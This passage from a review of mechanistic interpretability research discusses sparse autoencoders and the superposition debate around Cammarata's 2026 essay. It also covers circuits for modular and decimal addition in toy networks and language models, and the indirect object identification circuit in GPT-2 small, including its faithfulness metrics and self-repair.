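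In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes, a much simpler tool, for detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that were not in the training data. A linear probe on the model's ordinary activations did this almost perfectly. Probes that used a sparse autoencoder's features did clearly worse on the new kinds of request, and the team moved most of its effort away from sparse autoencoders. A single direction in the activations captured harmful intent, but no small set of the autoencoder's features captured it equally well. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that those features are the model's true features, though many of them may still be useful.

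Sparse autoencoders trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, can score about as well on common overall measures as those trained on the activations of trained models. This may be because the text itself consists of many sparse features, and a random network preserves much of that structure. Some features of trained models are clearly products of learning, but we can't tell from a good average score whether a particular autoencoder has found them.

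A real feature can still be mislabelled. Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates* gives an example from a related kind of dictionary. When a model was asked for the colour of grass in one word, two features that both seemed to mean "green" activated. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature turned out to concern hexadecimal colour codes, and suppressing it changed the model's answer when the question was about the code for green.

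The researchers then collected ten groups of features that looked alike and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick the feature in each group that would change a given answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature most strongly. Its score improved to 0.355 when it also saw which tokens and later features each one promoted. The usual method of naming features, which relies on those texts, is therefore a poor guide to what the features do, at least for features chosen because they look alike.

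Knowing the features would also not be enough to explain how they interact. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even perfectly identified features have to communicate through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features. Two unrelated features can therefore appear strongly connected. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found many connections between features that were never active together in millions of tokens.

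Sparse autoencoders also assume that features are directions. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) advises against building on that assumption. Hewitt trained a single vector that, when added to a language model's activations, made it perform a different task at each of four strengths. If a direction stood for one concept, adding more of it should strengthen the same effect. He also found two vectors that each produced one task but whose sum produced an unrelated third. Hewitt searched for vectors that behave this way, so they may not resemble the directions a model normally uses. But they show that a model's response to a direction can change completely depending on how strongly it is added.

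Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders to investigate worrying behaviour. The June issue of *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them valuable but unwieldy, because even a short conversation can activate thousands or millions of features, many of them about syntax or particular words. Averaging the activations over a whole turn gives far fewer features to read. A judge model preferred these features 77 per cent of the time for describing the turn as a whole, but they were worse at telling turns apart.

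### Cammarata's challenge

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had never needed to unpack most networks. Cammarata, who had helped discover polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, went back to the original examples and concluded that superposition was the wrong explanation for them.

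Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in 2019 that they used to introduce the idea of superposition. In it, a feature for cars seemed to spread into a group of neurons for dogs. They assumed that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could read it out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of the right kind. He now thinks that the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape that both have in common, according to the news site Newsroom America (2026).

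The essay's strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, which suggested that the network had run out of capacity. Cammarata blames the architecture, which he says overloaded the later layers, and weak tools that made the result look worse. He retrained the model with newer architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He then found 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

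In the toy model, a shortage of dimensions makes the network represent separate features in overlapping directions. Cammarata also trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes, which tests this explanation directly because it varies how much room the network has. Unlike the toy model, his smaller models had neurons for broader concepts. For example, they had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger models had several neurons for particular cars.

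Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers of InceptionV1 and found that at least some of the neurons nobody could interpret contributed to interpretable features. When researchers changed the activation function of some language models, the share of MLP neurons that a person could quickly explain rose from 35 to 60 per cent. But the change may have hidden other features more deeply, so interpretable neurons don't prove that a model has nothing in superposition.

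Cammarata proposes that most neurons that still look polysemantic started with one meaning and expanded from it, a process he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think its meanings were unrelated.

He estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure.

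Cammarata calls the new audits preliminary and says that the figures depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations to include. Weak activations matter because some toy neurons have one main feature and several lesser ones, and an audit based mainly on strong activations would miss their superposition. Cammarata says that weak activations mostly add related things, as when a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats. In the toy model, the features that most readily share a direction seldom occur together, so this pattern fits his account better. But the toy model also places features that do occur together side by side when it has too few dimensions to separate them.

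In November, Goodfire published more detailed measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised blocks of neurons called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in those experts to zero raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. The researchers also grouped each neuron's activations by their role in the model's circuits, and found that most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the others. They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. From these descriptions, a judge model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, and simulating the neurons' strong activations reversed 73 per cent of the reversible damage from an ablation.

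Random text is an easy comparison because even a roughly right description can beat it. The simulation is a better test because it measures effects on the model itself. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

### Replies to Cammarata

Newsroom America also reports two sceptical reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work internally. His objection would stand even if every neuron had an accurate label, because the labels would not explain how the neurons work together.

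The most detailed reply is inneratom-ai's *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), which measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their loss is to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. As models grew, the share of neurons needed fell, from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent in the Gemma 3 family, but the number rose, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. The number also rose in the other three families of non-mixture-of-experts models, though in one of them by a factor of only 1.4. inneratom-ai also found that the share reported for the model Goodfire studied left out an expert that is always active. Counting it raised the share of neurons kept from about 8 to 18 per cent.

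These results show that the explanation of a single prediction gets longer as models grow, which matters for anyone hoping to interpret a frontier model neuron by neuron. They don't show that neurons mix unrelated concepts, because a larger model could use more neurons that each have a clear meaning.

Other researchers have found evidence for Cammarata's view. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to a password-cracking program and to a question about the fourth Gospel. It adds the token "John" in both cases, because the program is John the Ripper and the Gospel's author is John. The neuron looks polysemantic only if we ignore what it adds. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added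 two unrelated concepts at once.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greatest, but not among the MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Liu and colleagues measured overlap at the end of the residual stream, and Goodfire studied MLP neurons, so their results don't contradict each other and both sides could be partly right.

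We don't know whether any of this applies to the leading closed models, though testingthewaters (2026) thinks at least some of Goodfire's work should transfer (*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*).

### Verdicts

The claim that large models represent more features than they have dimensions has **held in kind** at level 3, most clearly for the vectors that represent tokens. Measured loss also changes with width by about the predicted amount, but whether superposition causes this is **untested**. At level 4, the claim about the number of features is **untested**, because researchers chose in advance how many features to look for when they built dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

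Judging by the first audits, superposition has **failed** at level 3 as an explanation of why most neurons look meaningless. In the models examined so far, most neurons have a role that a short description can capture. For the few neurons that mix unrelated concepts, the explanation is **untested**, since nobody has repeated Cammarata's experiment on language models, varying size and architecture to see when such neurons appear. It is also **untested** at level 4.

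The claim that sparse autoencoders recover a model's true features has **held in part** at levels 3 and 4. The autoencoders find some features that change a model's behaviour when researchers adjust them, including in Claude 3 Sonnet, but they miss others that the model clearly has.

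## Modular addition: from a one-layer network to arithmetic in language models

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 8 + 5 = 1 modulo 12. It has become a standard task for toy models. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out nearly the whole method that one small network had learned for it. Other researchers have since looked for the same method in language models doing ordinary addition. They have found similar representations of numbers, but they disagree about how the models use them.

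The network was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and its task was to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, so it had memorised answers rather than learned to add. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose quickly to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

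### Adding angles on a clock

After the jump, the network represented each number as a point on several circles at once. On one circle, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k sets how far apart consecutive numbers are. The network used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On each circle, it combined the two angles in the way these identities describe:

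```
cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
```

A 12-hour clock shows how this works. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 sits at 240 degrees and 5 at 150. Their cosines and sines are (−0.5, −0.866) and (−0.866, 0.5), and the identities give

```
cosine: (−0.5)(−0.866) − (−0.866)(0.5) = 0.866
sine:   (−0.866)(−0.866) + (−0.5)(0.5) = 0.5
```

These are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, which is one o'clock.

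The network then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. But one circle hardly separates the right answer from its neighbours. On the clock, two o'clock scores 0.87, and with 113 positions the closest wrong answer would score 0.998. A second circle helps if it puts the numbers in a different order, for example with consecutive hours 150 degrees apart:

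| Hours away from the right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the 30-degree circle | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Score on the 150-degree circle | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Sum | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The best wrong answer now scores a full point less than the right one. If the five circles in the real network had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

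### How completely this explains the network

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that the weights and activations were periodic, then found further evidence. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's logits over all inputs and answers. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent and left accuracy unchanged.

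Ablations gave the strongest evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70 per cent. The researchers also found ten directions in the MLP's activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, that carried the answer to the output, and removing them made the network do worse than random guessing.

Once the researchers knew the final method, they could look for it earlier in training. Memorisation dominated for the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, the circles formed and took over more of the computation, but accuracy on unseen pairs barely changed. It jumped only when weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, removed the memorised answers. The sudden jump therefore came from a gradual change inside the network. It also depended on the set-up, since networks trained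 without weight decay or something similar never made the jump, and with enough training pairs there was no delay.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) replicated the result for addition modulo 113. Few networks have an explanation this complete, but Nanda and colleagues did not show exactly how the individual neurons carry out the multiplications.

### The pizza algorithm

Other small networks solve the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and learned the method described above, which they named the clock algorithm. In the other, they fixed the attention to weight the two numbers equally. That network also put numbers on circles, but it then took the midpoint of the two inputs.

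On the 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 8 (at 240 degrees) and 5 (at 150) lies at 195 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 390 degrees, or 30 after a full turn, which is again one o'clock. Every pair with the same sum has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to find which thin slice of the circle contains the midpoint. This is why the method is called "pizza". It requires something like an absolute value, which ReLU neurons compute easily, whereas the clock method requires multiplying the inputs.

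The pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre of the clock, but a different sum. The network's confidence should therefore depend on the difference between its inputs, and the researchers found that it did. After they reduced the network's number representations to a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in its logits, compared with about 75 per cent for the clock formula. The network got only 32.8 per cent of sums right with one circle, because of the opposite pairs, but 91.4 per cent with three.

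As the researchers varied the strength of attention and the width of the network, the learned algorithm switched sharply between clock and pizza. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others used methods with no circles at all. Clock and pizza both begin with numbers on circles, so researchers who find circles in a larger model can't tell from the circles alone which algorithm it uses.

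### One description for all the variants

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that these are versions of a single method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

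A network adding modulo a prime such as 113 has no exact remainders to use, so each neuron instead responds to a set of answers that sit close together on its own circle. Neurons with different frequencies respond to different sets, and the right answer is where these sets overlap. McCracken and colleagues found that this description fitted both clocks and pizzas, as well as plain MLPs and deeper networks. They also confirmed its prediction that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

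*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead explains one simple kind of network in more detail. The network has no attention and one hidden layer, usually with 512 neurons adding modulo 23. Each neuron comes to represent one frequency and gives a noisy, biased signal, but the phases of the neurons within each frequency are spread evenly around the circle, so most of the errors cancel when the network sums the signals. A neuron's frequency depends on its random starting weights, because the frequency that is strongest and best aligned at the start outgrows the rest. This explains much of what Nanda and colleagues left unexplained, although most of the proofs are for neurons that square their input rather than for ReLU.

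Whether the toy result is universal therefore depends on how abstractly we describe it. Nearly all of these networks seem to combine several periodic clues, but the steps that produce the clues differ even between networks with the same task and almost the same design.

### A helix in language models

Language models mostly do ordinary addition, so they would not necessarily use circles. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) trained a one-layer transformer on ordinary multi-digit addition and found that it handled the digits in separate parallel streams and used different algorithms for different digit positions.

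Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 6 to 8 billion parameters. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent of these correctly. The researchers found that they could approximate a model's internal representation of a number a by

```
h(a) ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)]   with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100
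```

where C is a fitted matrix and the list contains a sine and a cosine for each period T, nine entries in all. A number line that also winds around a circle is a helix, so they call this a generalised helix. The periods suit decimal numbers. The period-10 circle gives the last digit, and the period-2 circle gives whether the number is odd or even.

They tested the helix by patching. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the activations at that number with a fitted approximation of the right ones. The table gives the largest resulting increase in the right answer's logit at any layer, for four tasks:

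| What they patched in | a + b | a − 23 | a × 1.5 | Solve x − a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real activations | 8.34 | 7.45 | 7.86 | 6.70 |
| The helix | 7.21 | 7.05 | 5.16 | 4.56 |
| The nine directions with the most variance | 6.13 | 6.16 | 6.65 | 4.77 |
| A polynomial in a with nine terms | 3.09 | 2.93 | 4.84 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix reproduced 86 per cent of the real activations' effect and did better than the other approximations. It did worse on multiplication and the equation, so the model's representation of numbers probably contains more than the helix.

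They also traced the sum through GPT-J's 28 layers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into the answer. Helix-based formulas fitted to the most important 1 per cent of neurons gave about 75 per cent of the accuracy achieved with those neurons' real inputs.

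Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the model turns helices for a and b into one for a + b, but they could not isolate how it performs this central step. They suspect that it uses the trigonometric identities, so they call the method the clock algorithm. However, a pizza network also computes the angle for a + b, so finding the final helix doesn't distinguish the two algorithms. The a + b helix was also less important in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models, perhaps because Llama's MLPs have a different design. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the clock may be only one of several methods that a model uses together.

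### A bag of heuristics

A few months earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had concluded that language models don't use an algorithm for arithmetic. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B on all four basic operations. In Llama-3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough for nearly all of the model's performance on a given operation. One of these neurons responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to different patterns, such as an even first number.

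An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one such rule. Each rule makes the right answer only slightly more likely, but many together make it the most likely output. When the researchers ablated all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and accuracy on other sums fell less. They also followed Pythia-6.9B through training and found that these neurons developed gradually, with no sign that they replaced an earlier method.

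The 91 per cent figure depends on rules that the researchers wrote after looking at the neurons, and a neuron counted as a match if it overlapped with a rule by more than 60 per cent. The ablations are better evidence because they show that the rules predict which sums a neuron matters for. But the neurons' responses could still have something more general in common.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

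The only detailed evidence from a production model comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The study used attribution graphs, a method Anthropic introduced in *Circuit Tracing*, to trace how features influence one another in a more interpretable stand-in for the model.

For 36 + 59, the model uses parallel paths. On one, features for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to a feature for a sum near 92. On another, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for a sum ending in 5. This second path works like a memorised addition table. A number near 92 that ends in 5 is probably 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method people learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

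The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in text that wasn't written as arithmetic. In one example, the model had to predict the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared around 1960, so a volume's year is its number plus 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with one that adds two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is stronger evidence than another test on bare sums, because it shows the same part of the mechanism working in ordinary text.

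### Whether the accounts conflict

These two studies largely describe the same thing at different levels, although *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts research on arithmetic in language models into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic one and puts them on opposite sides. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the variables that the neurons read, while Nikankin and colleagues describe when each neuron is active. For example, a neuron that reads the period-2 circle will respond to even numbers, one that reads the period-10 circle can respond to sums ending in 5, and one that reads the straight part of the helix can respond to results in a certain range. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku fit both descriptions, with the last digit corresponding to the period-10 circle and the rough size to the line or the period-100 circle.

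Researchers still disagree about whether the model gets from two last digits to a third by applying one rule to every pair, as the clock algorithm does, or by looking up a stored answer for each pair. Anthropic's evidence looks like a lookup table, but its method breaks activity into many separate features, each active on few inputs, so a smooth rule might also appear as a set of table entries. Nikankin and colleagues take imperfect accuracy as a sign that there is no real algorithm, but a pizza network, which does follow an algorithm, also makes mistakes when it has too few circles.

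More recent work on Llama-3.1-8B supports a combined view. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked the model questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does not add modulo 12 as a toy network would, even though it represents the months on a circle. To add the numbers, it uses circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal addition rather than months. The researchers found 28 neurons in layer 18 that the model reuses across such tasks, divided into separate groups that each compute the sum for one period.

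This resembles the toy network in one respect, where most neurons also specialised in one frequency. But the language model didn't use the matching circle when given a task that actually is modular addition. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a shorter account of the same research, reports that changing the circles changes the month the model names. In a footnote, the researchers say they had to make the circles many times larger than their natural size, and they call the story compelling but incomplete.

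### Where the periods come from

A transformer trained only on modular addition develops circular representations of numbers because they help with the task, but language models might have them for another reason. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for periodic patterns in the way many kinds of system represent numbers. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, including DeepSeek-V3, and in word embeddings that predate transformers. The same peaks appear in a count of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others.

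A model may have a peak without being able to use the pattern. The peak shows that numbers ending in 3, say, differ *on average* from numbers ending in 4, but individual numbers may vary so much in other ways that the groups overlap. Fu and colleagues tested this by using linear probes to predict a number's remainder from its representation. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the probe for the last digit scored 85 on a 300-million-parameter transformer. On an LSTM, an older type of network, it did no better than chance, although the LSTM had a larger peak at period 10.

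They then changed the training text to find the source of the usable pattern. When they replaced every number with a random one, drawn according to how often each number appears overall, the peaks remained but the probe's score fell to chance. When they swapped the numbers in one text with those in another, the score for the last digit fell from 85 to 29. The transformer had therefore learned much of the pattern from the contexts in which different numbers appear, without any training aimed at arithmetic. Both the peaks and the probe scores rose smoothly during training, with no grokking.

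Training on arithmetic can also produce the pattern. Models developed it reliably when trained to add numbers of up to nine digits, split into several tokens, but not when every number was a single token, because such sums never require the model to wrap around. The number base also mattered, since in base 15 the models learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead.

This evidence weakens any argument that a model uses the clock algorithm because it has circular representations. Ordinary text can give a model usable circles before it has learned to add, and a model may have a circle, such as the one for months, that it doesn't use to compute a sum. Fu and colleagues list Nanda and colleagues among those who inferred too much from periodic patterns. That criticism is unfair, because Nanda and colleagues also tested the frequencies by ablation. Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching results don't depend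 on that inference either, but their claim about the clock algorithm goes further than those results.

### Models that write out their working

In all the language-model experiments described so far, the model produced the answer directly. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps first, and nobody appears to have published a test of whether they use the helix or the clock algorithm. According to *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, models use the written steps as an external memory. The related-work section of *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) cites evidence that models compute partial answers while writing the steps, not beforehand.

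The closest study, *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), found that simple probes on Gemma 2 2B IT, a small chat model, could recover both the model's answer to a sum and the correct answer. The study also examined word problems in which the model wrote out each addition as a separate step, but the results don't show how the model adds.

Writing out the steps could change which mechanism matters. A model that writes 6 + 9 = 15 and then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 never has to add two-digit numbers at once, so it may not need a separate path for the rough size of the sum. It still has to add single digits, which it could do with the circles or a table.

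### Verdicts

The claim that networks represent numbers by their positions on several circles has **held in kind** at level 3. Probes can read a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 almost perfectly in models of up to 671 billion parameters, and patching shows that models with 6 to 8 billion parameters use the helix to add. The periods differ from those in the toy network, where they depended on the random starting weights, and language models also represent a number's size along a straight line. At level 4 the claim is **untested**. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for last digits, but that doesn't show that it arranges them in a circle.

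The clock algorithm has **held in part** at level 3. Language models represent the sum with the same periods as the inputs, and in Llama-3.1-8B separate groups of neurons handle separate periods. But nobody has found the trigonometric step, or ruled out the pizza algorithm or a lookup table. At level 4 the clock algorithm is **untested**, since the last-digit features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are compatible with either a rule or a lookup table.

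The near-complete explanation of the toy network has **failed** to carry over at level 3. In GPT-J, the helix accounts for most of the effect of the inputs but less of what happens in the neurons, and it doesn't explain how the model combines the two numbers. For production models, the claim is **untested**, because the published graphs explain individual sums and don't measure how much of the model's arithmetic they cover.

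## Indirect object identification: from GPT-2 small to models of billions of parameters

Unlike research on modular addition, research on indirect object identification began with a real language model, and only the task is a toy. The model has to complete a sentence that mentions two people, one of them twice. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small does this. GPT-2 small learned from ordinary text, so the original finding is already at the second test level. The circuit they found became the most studied in any language model.

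### How GPT-2 small picks the name

Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

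A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. In GPT-2 small, attention heads carry out this rule in three steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where. Induction heads produce the same record by another route, with the help of previous-token heads.
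2. At the last word, "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) pick up this record and write a signal that turns later heads away from "John".
3. Three name mover heads, also at "to", attend to the name that is left and copy it, which raises the logit of "Mary".

Here, the induction heads' output mostly gives the S-inhibition heads the position of the first "John". The induction heads don't predict the token that followed it, although they would in repeated text.

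To find these heads, the researchers worked backwards from the logits with path patching. This form of activation patching replaces a head's output along a chosen path with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. They also tested what each type of head does. For example, if a name mover attends fully to a name, that name is among the five tokens with the highest logits in its output more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

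The circuit also has two negative name movers, which lower the logit of whatever name they attend to, perhaps to prevent overconfident predictions. Eight backup name movers do little copying until a researcher disables the ordinary name movers. In all, the circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes.

### What the 87 per cent measures

Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit as a whole. They replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on sentences with three unrelated names, and the logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10. The circuit therefore had a faithfulness of 87 per cent, meaning it kept that share of the model's performance. But they left all the MLP layers in place, and the model can't do the task without them, so the figure is for the circuit's 26 heads together with every MLP in the network.

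A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came even closer to the full model's score, so a good match doesn't show that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether both scores fell equally. They usually did, but a deliberate search for bad cases found sets of heads whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09 between the two scores, almost as large as the original logit difference.

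Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit fixed and varied the test:

| Change to the test | Effect on the faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Ablate individual connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Replace activations with those from one other sentence, not an average | Lower |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
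| Average over more sentences when computing the replacement | Higher |
| Work out a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100 per cent and others gave scores below zero. The choice in the last row changes the score through arithmetic alone. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's average gives 2 / 2.25, or 89 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75 and 200, which average 138 per cent.

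The original hypothesis was about particular connections at particular positions, so the test that fits it best ablates connections and distinguishes between positions. The median score on that test was well over 100 per cent, meaning the circuit separates the two names more sharply than the full model does. The circuit must therefore be missing something that normally reduces this separation. There is no standard correction for this, because the bias can also go in the opposite direction. On a copying task, Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection from the selected parts made circuits look up to 85 percentage points more accurate than keeping only the selected connections.

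Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task. Setting a head to zero also removes its contribution to predicting that a name comes next, so a circuit that survives this test has to include the parts that make that prediction. Replacing a head's output with its average on similar sentences keeps that contribution, so it tests only how the model chooses between names. Neither method is wrong, but their scores can't be compared. This weakens any claim that the circuit transfers to larger models, since researchers who study those models rarely repeat the original test exactly.

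### Harmless changes to the sentence

If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away, so that both names occurred twice. The model ranked the wrong name higher 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent on the usual sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4 per cent. This is good evidence for the algorithm, because the prediction came from the circuit and could have failed.

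The isolated circuit, however, does better than the full model on these passages. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) traces this to how the test cuts connections. The duplicate token heads receive input only from the second "John", so the circuit doesn't detect that "Mary" is repeated too. Restoring ten connections from the repeated "Mary" makes the circuit behave much more like the full model, and it still uses all the original components. Wang and colleagues seem to have found the right heads but missed some of the connections between them.

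uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the worst cases among a million pairs of ordinary sentences. One sentence of each pair was the input, and the other supplied the activations for everything outside the circuit. They measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's, which is zero when the two agree exactly. It averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64. A circuit for a different task, completing a date range with a later year, averaged 2.09 and never exceeded 5.31. The worst sentences for the name circuit often had someone giving a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts.

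This test is harsher than the original because the replacement sentences could differ in place and object as well as in names. KL divergence also covers every word in the vocabulary, so the circuit is penalized for disagreements unrelated to Mary or John. Still, Miller and colleagues also found wide variation between sentences when they scored only the two names. Makou and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Franco and colleagues in which circuits traced on single prompts fell into several recurring families.

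How well the model does the task depends on the prompts. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one only 57 per cent of the time, and the right name was its top prediction in 13 per cent of cases. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent. A circuit found on sentences the model almost always gets right may not describe what it does on harder ones.

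### Why removing the name movers does so little

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because the backup heads took over, an effect researchers call self-repair.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages redundancy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that layers compensate for one another even in language models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

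*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) describes a simpler possibility. Suppose an early part adds x to a logit, and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. If a researcher removes the early part, the later one stops subtracting. The logit then falls by 0.3x instead of x, and the model seems to have repaired 0.7x of the damage. The paper also attributes some self-repair to layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each layer processes it.

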